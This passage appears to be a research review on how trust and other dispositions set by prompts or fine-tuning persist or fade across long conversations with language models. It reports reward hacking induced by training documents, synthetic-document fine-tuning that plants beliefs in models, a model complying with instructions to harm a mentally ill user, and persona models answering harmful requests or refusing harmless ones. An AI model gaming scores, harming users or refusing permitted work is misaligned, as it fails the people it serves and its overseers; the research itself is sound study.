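The score is easy to compute and needs no judge, but it measures change in the text, which can differ from change in the disposition. Suppose the wary help-desk model first says "I'd need to see some proof of identity" and later says "Sorry, nobody gets in until security has confirmed who they are." The model is still just as wary, even though the wording is very different. If it instead says "I wouldn't need to see any proof of identity", its disposition has reversed with almost no change in wording. The score also doesn't show the direction of a change, so a model that has become more trusting can get the same score as one that has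 become less trusting.

Some change in the answers may be correct. A character who arrives anxious about a debt and gets good advice ought to feel better by the end of the conversation. Two answers to the same question will also usually differ by chance, even with no conversation between them, so a researcher should first measure that chance difference and count only change that exceeds it.

Luo and Laban used the score mainly to compare two ways of storing the same kind of conversation, with the randomness turned off. This is reasonable because most of these problems affect both sides of the comparison. Treating a score of, say, 0.2 as evidence that a model's character had changed would be much riskier. For a disposition such as trust, counting how often the model accepts an unsupported claim is more informative.

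### How much of a shift remains?

Once there is a rate to count, the retained shift shows how much of a prompt's initial effect is left. It compares the prompted model with an unprompted control at the same turn:

$$\text{retained shift at turn } t = \frac{p_t - c_t}{p_1 - c_1}$$

Here *p* is the rate for the prompted model and *c* is the rate for the control. The same formula works for fine-tuning, with the original model as the control.

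In an invented example, a model cooperates 30% of the time by default, and a prompt raises this to 80% at turn 1. At turn 20, the prompted model cooperates 55% of the time and the unprompted control 35%. The prompt's effect has fallen from 50 percentage points to 20, so the retained shift is (55 − 35) / (80 − 30) = 40%. A researcher who ignored the control would calculate (55 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 50%. The extra 10 percentage points would come from a general rise in cooperation that also occurred without the prompt.

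The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on four separate rates. If each rate is measured from 100 independent conversations, the 95% range around that 40% is about 11% to 69%. With 1,000 conversations per rate, it narrows to 31% to 49%. The ratio becomes useless when the initial shift is small, because the denominator is then close to zero.

A low retained shift doesn't always mean that the prompted model has changed. If the prompted model had stayed at 80% while the control rose to 75%, the retained shift would be only 10%. The prompt would have become almost unnecessary, which is different from wearing off. All four rates are therefore worth reporting along with the ratio.

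Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues included the control this calculation needs, models with no assigned character. Between turns 6 and 18, the judges' ratings of characters with strong symptoms fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale, while ratings of the control models rose by 0.4, so the gap between them shrank by 3.9 points. In a separate experiment with single replies, the gap was about 17.8 points. If it was similar at turn 6, it had shrunk by roughly a fifth by turn 18. The true loss could be larger, because any fading in the first five turns came before the first measurement, and because the judges read the whole conversation each time, so vivid early replies still counted at turn 18.

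### What models report and what they do

The same models' self-reported symptoms changed by no more than 0.2 points on average for any of the three characters, even though the judges saw the strong and moderate characters fade. A likely reason is that the description of the character was still in the context. A model can answer "Do you lose things?" from the description, even if the character it is playing hasn't lost anything for ten turns. If so, the questionnaire tests whether the model can find its instructions, which is much easier than following them.

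Self-reports matched the judges' ratings poorly even when the models had no character to play. In the single-reply experiment, these models rated their own ADHD symptoms at an average of 14.7 out of 36, while the judges gave their writing 2.2.

Mannekote and colleagues found a similar gap in the trust game, using older models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 27B). They first asked each model how a person's traits would affect trust, for example whether older people would trust more than younger ones. Each model then played the sender as each of 50 invented people, and the researchers compared its predictions with the amounts it sent.

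How well the predicted order of the amounts matched the actual order depended heavily on the trait. All three models correctly predicted the order for openness to experience, but for education, every model's predicted order was unrelated or opposite to the actual one. Results for other traits are hard to interpret, because the order for a trait with only two values, such as citizenship, can only match perfectly or be reversed. Explaining the rules of the game before asking for the predictions didn't improve them overall.

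Models that got the order right could still get the size wrong. When they predicted amounts in dollars, their estimates of how much of the variation openness would explain were off by more than 50 percentage points. Models also tended to predict their own moves less accurately the more rounds ahead they had to predict. These results concern a model's predictions about characters it plays, so they don't show that a model would misreport its own default. But they are a good reason not to replace a game or a realistic request with the question "How trusting are you?"

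### Can judges detect drift?

A different problem with observing behaviour is that someone has to score it. Rein and colleagues planned to measure how models' crisis support changed from turn to turn, but withdrew the measure after three clinicians agreed little more than chance would predict. The clinicians had rated 492 individual replies for safety and fitness to send. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached about 0.03 on safety and 0.05 on fitness to send.

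When the clinicians checked the final replies in the same conversations against specific criteria, such as whether the reply gave the number of a crisis line, their agreement was 0.64, so carelessness doesn't explain the low agreement on the other ratings. The agreement statistic can also fall close to zero when almost every reply gets the same rating, even if the raters rarely disagree. Whatever the cause of the low agreement, those ratings couldn't show where a conversation had gone wrong. Among the specific criteria, agreement was highest on whether the reply contained identifiable content and lowest on whether the model had recognised the user's distress. Whether a model asked for proof is therefore likely to be a better test question than whether it was wary.

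LLM judges can match human raters quite well on average. In Rein and colleagues' benchmark, a panel of three LLM judges agreed with clinicians (0.73) more than the clinicians agreed with each other. A second panel of entirely different judges ranked the 25 models in almost the same order but scored them 4.5 percentage points lower on average. Drift studies should therefore use the same judges throughout, because a change of judges could be mistaken for a change in the model.

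A judge that is always too harsh does less damage, because most of the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one turn's score from another's. Wang and colleagues' judge, Claude Opus 4.8, disagreed with a human rater on 40 of 150 items and gave the lower score in 38 of them. A judge whose errors grow with the length of the conversation is a greater danger. Agreement between Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' three judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. The researchers had checked these judges against five psychologists, with excellent results, but only on single pieces of writing.

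An LLM judge can also agree with people on a conversation's score but not on its faults. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) compared its judge with people who read the same 50 conversations. Their scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.84, but the judge and the majority of people rarely chose the same specific faults (0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). That is tolerable for ranking models but a serious problem for studying drift, where researchers need to know what changed.

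One partial remedy is to show the judge single replies from early and late turns, in random order and without turn numbers, mixed with replies from the unprompted control. This works only when a reply makes sense without the conversation before it.

### Comparing one turn with many

Single-turn tests take far less work than multi-turn tests, so they would be useful if they predicted how a model behaves over a long conversation. The largest comparison of the two, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), measures how well models do tasks rather than their dispositions. It split each of 600 tasks, in areas such as programming and arithmetic, into pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and two melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours to reach 60. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user revealed one fact at a time and could mention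 the melting last. A model that answered before then would say three hours, and might stick to that approach after learning about the melting.

Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived over several turns. Giving the models all the pieces in one list brought performance back to about 95% of the original level, so the rewording explained little of the loss. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times, which let them separate ability from reliability. The score on a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

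These results date from May 2025, and newer models have replaced the strongest ones tested (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The results also don't show that a model becomes more or less trusting as a conversation goes on. But the same method can be applied to newer models and to trust. For example, a help-desk model might ask for proof 80% of the time at turn 1 and still average 80% at turn 20, even though it now asks every time after half of the conversations and only 60% of the time after the other half. A researcher would notice this only by repeating the question several times after each conversation history.

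Graf and colleagues gave each of ten models the same requests alone and after a related conversation, then had GPT-4.1 choose between the two replies. If a model did equally well in both settings, GPT-4.1 would choose the reply given after the conversation 50% of the time. It chose that reply less often for nine of the models, from 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B to 48.5% for Qwen3 32B, with GPT-5.2 at 47.6%. For Qwen3 8B, it chose that reply 53.2% of the time.

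GPT-4.1's replies in conversation won only 42.0% of the time against its own single-turn replies. The difference barely showed against a fixed set of answers from an older model, where GPT-4.1 won 83.4% of the time on single requests and 82.5% in conversation. LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, however, and the 42.0% score doesn't correct for length, so part of the gap could reflect shorter replies in conversation. The score measures quality, but a researcher could use the same design to study trust by having the judge choose the more trusting reply instead of the better one.

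### Safety tests

Safety tests come closer to measuring dispositions, because they record what a model chooses to do. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models in 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under growing pressure. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw its criticism. Average scores ranged from 2.92 out of 5 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

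Petrova and Burden argue that scenarios like these reveal tendencies that single-turn tests miss. That is plausible, but the scores are for whole scenarios, so they don't show how many failures the first message alone would have produced. In some scenarios, the user applied more pressure only if the model had already shown some weakness. This saves money but assumes that a model with a firm first reply would have stayed firm, which a multi-turn test should check.

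The correlation between scores gives the assumption some support. A single underlying factor accounted for 60% of the variation across the 37 behaviours tested, so a model that did well on one usually did well on most others. If alignment is that general, even a short test might rank models tolerably well. But the sample was small for this kind of analysis, and the factor was also strongly related to the models' capability.

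Wang and colleagues compare the two kinds of test more directly, using 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations about risks to Chinese teenagers on 13 open models, most of them now fairly old. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but some models moved several places. InternLM2.5-20B came first on single messages and third in conversation, GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

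Some of that reshuffling is probably noise. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The two tests also used different situations, which may have changed the order instead of the extra turns. Even two multi-turn tests can disagree by this much. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) ranked 22 models on six conversational skills, and the ranking for keeping track of changing requirements correlated at only 0.47 to 0.64 with the rankings for four of the other skills.

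The conversations did expose weaknesses that single-turn tests can't. In some, the user and model built up a relationship before the user appealed to loyalty or secrecy, so the pressure came from the earlier turns. The models' behaviour made the risk worse to some degree in 70% of these conversations, and GLM-4-32B, the best model in conversation, failed six of its ten.

Rein and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they met 74.2% of the clinicians' weighted criteria in single-turn cases and 68.5% in multi-turn ones. The two sets contained different cases, and Rein and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the extra turns. The scoring rule may also contribute, because it counted only the final reply. Crediting help offered at any turn would have marked another 13.5% of criteria as met, which is more than the gap.

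Rodríguez and colleagues found no general effect of additional turns. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that can use tools, and compared refusals after one exchange with refusals when the model worked through the whole task:

| Model | Refused after one exchange (%) | Refused by the end of a full task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.9 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 69.0 | 61.9 |
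| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.2 | 57.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 39.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 31.6 |

Four models refused more in the longer test and four refused less. The average difference was 6.3 percentage points, or 3.8 without Llama-3.1-8B. The models' ranking barely changed, and the two tests gave the same result for about 88% of individual requests. The comparison is rough because the prompts and tools also differed, and a model that did part of the harmful task before refusing was still counted as refusing.

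The setting made a much larger difference than the number of turns. Moving the same single-turn requests from chat to tool use lowered the refusal rate by 16 to 84 percentage points. A single exchange with tools would therefore be a better test of how a model behaves with tools than a long chat.

### When is a short test enough?

A short test can usually separate models that differ widely, as long as it matches the setting in which people will use them. The AgentHarm results support this for refusals, and Wang and colleagues' results support it more weakly. Neither supports using a short test to choose between models with similar scores. A short test can also be far off on a model's exact rate. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused four times as often in the longer test.

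A single-turn test can measure how far a prompt shifts a model's disposition, but it is a poor guide to how long the shift will last. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' study, judges scored single replies from models prompted to play a person with strong symptoms. GPT-5.1 scored 22.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.5. Over the long conversation, their scores fell by similar amounts, 5.5 and 4.8 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by only 1.6. GPT-5.1's higher first score didn't prevent the decline, so a company that relies on a prompt has to test it over conversations as long as the ones it will be used in.

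A short test also can't detect risks that build up over earlier turns, such as when a user gradually gains trust or a partner in a game defects after nine friendly rounds.

In less obvious cases, it makes sense to run a sample of the same questions both alone and after realistic conversations. If the answers match, the single-turn test is enough for routine checks until the model or the prompt changes. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference around a rate of 50% takes nearly 400 independent conversations in each condition. Frozen histories make this more practical, since the model has to write only one new reply per test, however long the conversation before it.

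## How long does a disposition set by a prompt last?

Prompts can change a model's first replies a great deal. *EigenBench* combined five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3) with five system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the others asked for a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate assistant. Each of the 25 combinations answered open-ended questions and judged which of two answers was kinder. These judgements produced a kindness score for each combination, with the verdicts of high scorers counting for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the empathetic prompt scored highest. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%.

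To split the variation, the researchers averaged each model's five scores. With *T* for the score and *m* for the model, the calculation is

$$\text{Var}(T) = \text{Var}\big[E(T \mid m)\big] + E\big[\text{Var}(T \mid m)\big]$$

The first term after the equals sign measures how much the five models' averages differ, and it makes up the 21%. Everything else counts towards the persona, including cases where the same prompt affects two models differently. Suppose a prompt raises one model's score from 1 to 3 and lowers another's from 3 to 1. The formula attributes all of that variation to the prompt, even though the prompt makes no difference on average. So the prompts alone could explain at most 79%, and that figure applies to one trait in single replies.

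Some traits are harder to set than others. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave personas to five open models and checked whether their survey answers, essays, social media posts and short chats all expressed the assigned trait. The models expressed happiness and sadness clearly, but antagonism, carelessness and neuroticism less reliably. Reusens and colleagues attribute this partly to a bias toward socially desirable answers. Psychologists usually treat trust in others as part of agreeableness, the opposite of antagonism, so a prompt for wariness may have a weaker effect from the start than a prompt for trust.

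### Characters in long conversations

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested how long a persona lasts in conversations of 102 rounds. They told seven models to play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about topics such as its childhood or favourite food. In others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

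The researchers then cut each conversation at ten points, from no history to the full 102 rounds, and asked the same test questions at each point. As a baseline, they also ran the same conversations without a persona.

The models drifted from their characters in both kinds of conversation, but much sooner when the user wanted help. In those conversations, their replies were significantly less faithful to the character by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the decline became significant only in the final rounds. A help desk is much more like the conversations about recipes and travel, so results from role-play may overstate how long its prompts last.

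The models drifted back towards their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic. In a personality test, their answers moved away from the character's profile and towards the baseline's. The researchers also used software to find word patterns that distinguished the persona's answers from the baseline's. For example, "Magnificent" marked Gemini 2.5 Flash's version of Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, while "As an AI" marked its ordinary answers. The software found 41% fewer of these patterns after the full conversations than at the start.

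Answers to test questions about the character's own history or expertise got worse over time after both kinds of conversation, interviews included, with no significant difference between the two.

The description of the character was still in the models' context window, the most text a model can take in at once, when they stopped following it. The longest conversations filled 9% of the window for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73% for the larger Nemotron. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suspect that the growing conversation dilutes the description's influence. Length alone can't explain the gap between interviews and requests for help, however, because the gap remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same amount of text.

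Larger models kept their characters better, but even the largest declined significantly. All seven models date from 2025. Newer models may hold a persona longer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the ADHD study, although GPT-5.1's persona faded much more. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in long coding sessions across 23 frontier models from ten organisations, but it tracked the assistant's usual manner, not a trait set by a prompt.

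Models playing a character were also more willing than the baseline to answer harmful requests at the start, but across the models, refusals rose until they matched or exceeded the baseline. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered in character when asked how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds of interview.

Reversion doesn't fully explain how refusals changed. The characters also began by refusing more harmless requests than the baseline did, and they refused even more as the interviews continued. Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch called Mary Sibley, at first helped with a massacre scene for a television show but refused after 102 rounds. If the models had only been returning to their defaults, these refusals should have become rarer, as they did in the conversations about everyday tasks.

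### Cold and sarcastic prompts

The matched comparison by Reani and colleagues gives a better idea of how much of a prompt's effect remains. Besides the cold prompt, they tested a sarcastic one with instructions to mock and annoy the user while still giving sound advice. The 100 scripted conversations covered entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health.

An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities. For the sarcastic prompt, the relevant ones were harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness. For the cold prompt, they were empathic language and how human the model seemed. The distance from default is the average difference between the scores of a model's prompted and unprompted replies, ignoring its direction:

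| Model | Sarcastic: early distance | Sarcastic: late distance | Share left | Cold: early distance | Cold: late distance | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 42% | 2.71 | 1.96 | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 39% | 2.61 | 2.12 | 81% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 96% | 2.97 | 2.51 | 85% |

The share left is the late distance divided by the early one, so it approximates the retained shift. It is probably too high, because the early figure averages the first 33 turns, during which some of the effect may already have faded. The distance also wouldn't fall to zero even if the effect disappeared, since two unprompted replies to the same message would differ a little by chance.

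How long a prompt's effect lasts depends on both the model and the trait. GPT-4o-mini lost most of its sarcasm but kept about four-fifths of its coldness. Gemini-2.5-Flash kept nearly all of its sarcasm and lost more of its coldness. Testing only a sarcastic prompt on these models would therefore show little about how well they stay cold.

The default replies also became less warm over the 100 turns, which explains part of the shrinking gap between them and the replies under the cold prompt. DeepSeek-V3's scores for empathy and human-likeness under the cold prompt rose by 0.82 points, but the gap shrank by 1.15, so the other 0.33 must have come from the default replies. The same subtraction gives about 0.29 points for Gemini and 0.21 for GPT-4o-mini. Roughly 30% to 40% of the narrowing therefore came from the change in the default replies, and the rest from the prompted model warming up.

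How much a prompt's effect faded also depended on the subject of the conversation. Averaged over the models, the cold prompt's distance from default shrank by 1.29 points in conversations about mental health and 0.92 in medicine, but only about 0.6 in finance and entertainment. Sarcasm faded most in finance (2.45 points) and least in entertainment (1.02). Reani and colleagues suggest that the pull towards the default is strongest where developers see the most risk. Another possible explanation for the cold prompt's results is that people discussing their mental health write more emotional messages, which give a model more occasions to respond warmly.

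Two features of the method weaken these results. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the users' messages and judged the replies, and it was also one of the models tested. Its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters on harm and emotion (correlations of about 0.9) but only moderately on how human a reply seemed (0.54), and that score makes up half of the cold measure.

A more serious problem is that the software used a sliding window, which drops older messages once a conversation gets long. The paper doesn't report whether the system prompt always stayed in the window. If it dropped out, removing the instruction would explain some of the "fading". Gemini's lasting sarcasm is some evidence against this, but a model can also stay in character by continuing the style of its recent replies.

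### When fading is welcome

A disposition set by a prompt can fade for the better, as when the prompt told the model to annoy users or gave it a character willing to answer dangerous questions. In the interviews that Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran, the models also got better at following general instructions as their characters faded, until they matched the baseline. But a company that has chosen a character for its product would still regard the fading as a failure, and a tutor told to ask questions instead of giving answers would be less useful if it went back to giving answers.

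The cold prompt is a harder case. Reani and colleagues argue that people may have good reasons to want a distant assistant, especially for medical or financial advice, where warmth can encourage too much trust. If the style doesn't last, the user has less control than the settings appear to offer. Each time the model returns to its default, the developer's choice of style replaces the user's.

Reversion isn't a dependable safeguard against harmful prompts either, because a model could do damage before it reverts. In a separate test with 100 trials per model, Reani and colleagues told the three models to be unethical and psychologically harmful, then sent a single message from a user with a serious mental health problem. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the instruction every time, and DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt. Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose sarcasm had barely faded, complied every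 time. Because each trial used only one message, the test can't show whether the harmful persona would have worn off.

Whether a model should be more or less trusting depends on its job. A company that uses a model at its help desk would want a prompt that makes the model wary to have a lasting effect. If someone had prompted the model to believe whatever a caller claimed, the company would be better off if the effect faded quickly.

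### Trust set by a prompt

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared trust set by a system prompt with trust built in conversation. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself. The system prompts described a relationship with the partner, for example as a trusted confidant or a long-time collaborator. To build trust without such a prompt, they either had the two copies exchange three rounds of small talk or gave the model a prewritten conversation of the same length, such as one between friends who play video games together. They also combined the system prompts with small talk.

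The researchers then measured trust in several ways:

- **What the model said.** It answered 18 questions from a psychological questionnaire about close relationships, such as whether its partner was dependable.
- **What it did with money.** It answered 36 questions about investing, lending or sharing up to $10, $1,000 or $100,000.
- **How easily it changed its mind.** Its partner argued against its usual answer to a question, such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere, and the researchers checked whether the answer changed.

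The argument for each question was the same whatever came before it, so any extra persuasion came from the system prompt or the earlier conversation.

Trust-building made all three models easier to persuade, and system prompts combined with small talk generally worked best. On the money questions, that combination did worst and system prompts alone did best, mainly with Gemini. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed little improvement, and DeepSeek-V3 became less willing to hand over money when the sums were large. On the questionnaire, small talk greatly increased GPT-4o's and Gemini's stated faith in their partners but hardly affected DeepSeek-V3's answers.

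Buyl and colleagues compared the three kinds of measure across all 24 versions of their prompts and conversations. The correlations between them ranged from weak to strongly negative, so the versions that did most to raise one measure often did least to raise another. The questionnaire therefore can't replace a test of behaviour, though this doesn't mean that a model that reports more trust will act with less.

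The tests may explain some of the disagreement. Several of the money questions offered nothing in return, so they measured generosity as much as trust. The questionnaire asked about a partner's past conduct, but the model had seen almost none of it. One system prompt told the model that it was "open to persuasion", so its effect on persuasion could simply be the model following instructions. Persuasion is still the most relevant measure for a help desk, where the danger is that a friendly stranger talks the model into something it would normally refuse.

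The experiment provides very little evidence about how long prompted trust lasts. Its most relevant finding is that three rounds of small talk strengthened the system prompts' effect on persuasion and weakened their effect on the money questions. But the small talk was meant to build trust, so this finding can't show what would happen after three rounds of neutral conversation, let alone forty.

**No published study appears to have followed a prompted trust disposition through a long conversation.** The closest is the trust-game work of Mannekote and colleagues, but their prompts described a person's traits instead of telling the model how much to trust, and they did not set out to test whether the prompt's effect faded. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes earlier work that gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet aggressive, cooperative or neutral dispositions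 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. That work examined which dispositions would succeed, not whether each one lasted.

Given the results for style and character, prompted trust probably fades somewhat, at least in older models. The results don't support a numerical forecast, since even in the 100-turn study the share of the effect that remained ranged from 39% to 96%. Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. They would give a model a wary prompt, a trusting prompt or no prompt, ask it the persuasion questions from Buyl and colleagues after neutral conversations of different lengths, and measure how quickly the three sets of answers converged.

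### When the prompt disappears

Software can also lose a prompt altogether. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines a personal assistant called Paul that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. The software regularly sent Paul automated messages, called heartbeats, asking it to check whether anything needed attention. After a series of these, the user greeted Paul on Discord. The model replied that it couldn't message the user there and referred to Paul as someone else.

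Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona. But when he kept the persona in the system prompt, none of 46 tests produced the failure, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word. The software had caused the failure by sending the persona when a session began but leaving it out whenever the session resumed. In one check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the next, while the conversation history stayed intact.

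This accident made it possible to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the history. In the main experiment, Fraile Navarro sent the persona either on every turn or only on the first, followed by 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then the user's greeting. The model behaved normally in all 20 sessions with the persona on every turn, but failed in 37 of the 40 with the persona only on the first. All ten of the first-turn-only sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and adding more heartbeats did not raise the failure rate.

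The conversation alone could sometimes maintain the persona without the prompt. The model stayed in character in all 20 sessions when the heartbeats were replaced with an exchange with a person, full of references to Paul's identity. The heartbeats were automated and contained little about who Paul was, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Restoring the prompt brought Paul back in every test, including five in which the persona appeared, disappeared and returned within one conversation.

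The failure was often hard to see. When the user contradicted the confused model, as in the original incident, it went back to normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. To find out whether Paul had really returned, Fraile Navarro ran a larger set of sessions and asked the models that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the prompt. (He revised the scoring after the raters disagreed about answers that mentioned both Paul and Claude. The original scoring gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the conclusion is the same.)

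In another test, the user's greeting left out Paul's name. None of the ten models without the persona prompt showed obvious confusion, but all ten said they were Claude when asked. They could hold an ordinary conversation without showing that the persona had gone.

These results come from one model and one software system. They also concern the name a model gives itself, which may not change at the same time as its level of trust or its manner. After the model lost Paul's prompt, it still had the software's own 27,478-character system prompt, so some of what looks like a return to the model's default may be a response to those instructions.

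Three months after the incident with Paul, other users of the software reported the same problem, and its developers changed the default so that the software sends the persona with every turn. A help-desk model could lose the prompt that makes it wary in the same way and still give polite, competent answers until a stranger asked for access to an account. This would look like drift to anyone reading the conversation. Recording everything the software sends to the model on every turn, including the system prompt, makes it possible to tell a lost prompt from drift.

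## Can fine-tuning make a model trust or distrust people?

A fine-tuned disposition is stored in the weights, so software can't lose it between turns the way it lost Paul's prompt. Kumar and colleagues tried to make models trust or distrust people by training them on documents about chatbot users, without showing them any trusting or wary replies. The training almost completely changed what the models said about people. It also changed how they treated people, though not always in the direction their stated beliefs would suggest.

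### Training on documents

The method is called synthetic-document fine-tuning. One language model writes thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles, research papers and forum threads, that all treat the same claim as true. Researchers then train another model to predict this text, as in pre-training. The documents can change the model's behaviour without containing examples of it. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing whether Claude games the scoring of its tasks could make a model do so more or less often.

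In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold beliefs acquired this way. The new beliefs often, but not always, behaved like the model's other knowledge, while beliefs stated in a prompt were shallower. The documents didn't need to be very realistic. In these tests, it mattered much more that they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

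Training on documents changes many things about a model besides the intended belief, so comparing it with the original model can mislead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes how to avoid this by training two copies of a model on matched sets of documents that imply opposite claims. Any difference between the copies should then come from the claim. Training also avoids stating the belief in the prompt, which the model might take as a sign that someone is testing it.

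Kumar and colleagues used four matched sets. They started with 1,625 scenarios drawn from public reports on how people use chatbots, each consisting of a field, a role and a task. In one, a product manager asks a chatbot to help draft a strategy document. For each scenario, a model wrote several outlines with a gap where the person's motive would go, and then four versions of each document, which filled the gap differently:

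- **Prosocial:** the manager wants to make the product easier to use for people with severe motor impairments.
- **Self-advancing:** the manager wants to win over the leadership and get ahead, by fair means.
- **Task-focused:** the manager needs the document to meet a project milestone.
- **Antisocial:** the manager wants to deceive executives into granting a bigger budget and leave the engineers with impossible deadlines.

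The four versions shared names, places, genre and approximate length. Each presented its motive as the main reason people use chatbots in general, which is deliberately a much stronger claim than any real report would make. Each set had 12,358 training documents, totaling about 11 million words. Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set and repeated most of the work with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Both are mid-sized open models, well behind the best available now.

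The copies adopted the beliefs in their training documents. The original Qwen model agreed with 7% of claims that users are mostly exploitative, while the copies trained on the antisocial documents agreed with 98%. The copies' estimates of users' motives remained far apart even when a system prompt said that their training had been false and asked what they really believed. Kumar and colleagues also found a direction in the original model's activations that separated true statements about cities and translations from false ones. Along that direction, each copy represented its own documents' claims as truer than the other sets' claims.

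The antisocial copies' distrust extended to people in general, though it was weaker than their distrust of chatbot users. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, their average trust in people in general was 1.67, compared with 4.00 for the original model. Their trust in chatbot users was 1.00, the lowest possible score. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar pattern in models trained on liberal or conservative conversations, whose political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics.

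### What the models did with money

When the models played the trust game with no record of the partner's past behaviour, the antisocial copies sent people less of their $10 than the prosocial copies did, but both sent more than the original model. The original sent a stranger $1.54 on average, while the antisocial copies, whose answers expressed trust in almost nobody, sent $3.47. When the partner was a chatbot user, the original sent $0.42 and the antisocial copies sent $3.01.

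In a separate call, Kumar and colleagues asked each model to predict how much it would get back if it sent the full $10. The original model predicted that a stranger would return $11.30, a profit of $1.30, yet it kept most of its money. The antisocial copies sent more than twice as much as the original, even though they predicted getting back only $9.73.

Generosity may explain part of this result. When the partner had no way to return anything, the original model gave a person nothing, while the three antisocial copies gave $3.02 on average, with wide variation between them. If those gifts reflect how the copies play in general, much of the $3.47 wasn't trust. Fine-tuning on any of these documents may have made Qwen more willing to give away imaginary money, in which case only the comparison between copies is evidence about trust.

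In OLMo, by contrast, the documents shifted giving in both directions. The original version sent a stranger $2.30, the antisocial copies $1.10 and the prosocial copies $3.40. However, the antisocial copies expected slightly more back than the prosocial ones ($13.20 and $12.60), even though they sent less. In both models, prosocial copies send strangers more than antisocial copies do.

Kumar and colleagues also gave the models a record of ten exchanges between the partner and other people. In some versions a random device, not the partner, decided how much to return, with the same amounts in its record. The average amounts that the Qwen models sent, in dollars, were:

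| Partner and record | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Chatbot user, generous record | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Random device, generous record | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Person, exploitative record | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative record | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The most striking difference is in the last two rows. After an exploitative record of ten low returns, the antisocial copies sent a person $0.08 and a device $7.19, while the original model treated the two about the same. Sending the device that much was poor judgement, since its record was as bad as the person's and a player worried only about losing money would avoid both. The documents seem to have taught the antisocial copies to expect exploitation from people in particular, which is closer to the usual meaning of distrust than just forecasting low returns.

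OLMo's antisocial copies also favoured the device, but by a smaller margin ($3.50 to $1.50). Its prosocial copies sent the device more than its antisocial copies did, $6.50, so the reversal between antisocial and prosocial copies in the table's last row is specific to Qwen.

The table also helps explain why the prosocial copies still sent money after ten exploitative exchanges. The original model sent almost as much, so prosocial training had barely changed how Qwen responds to a long record of exploitation. Antisocial training, by contrast, had almost stopped it from sending people money at all.

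### Suspicion that resists evidence

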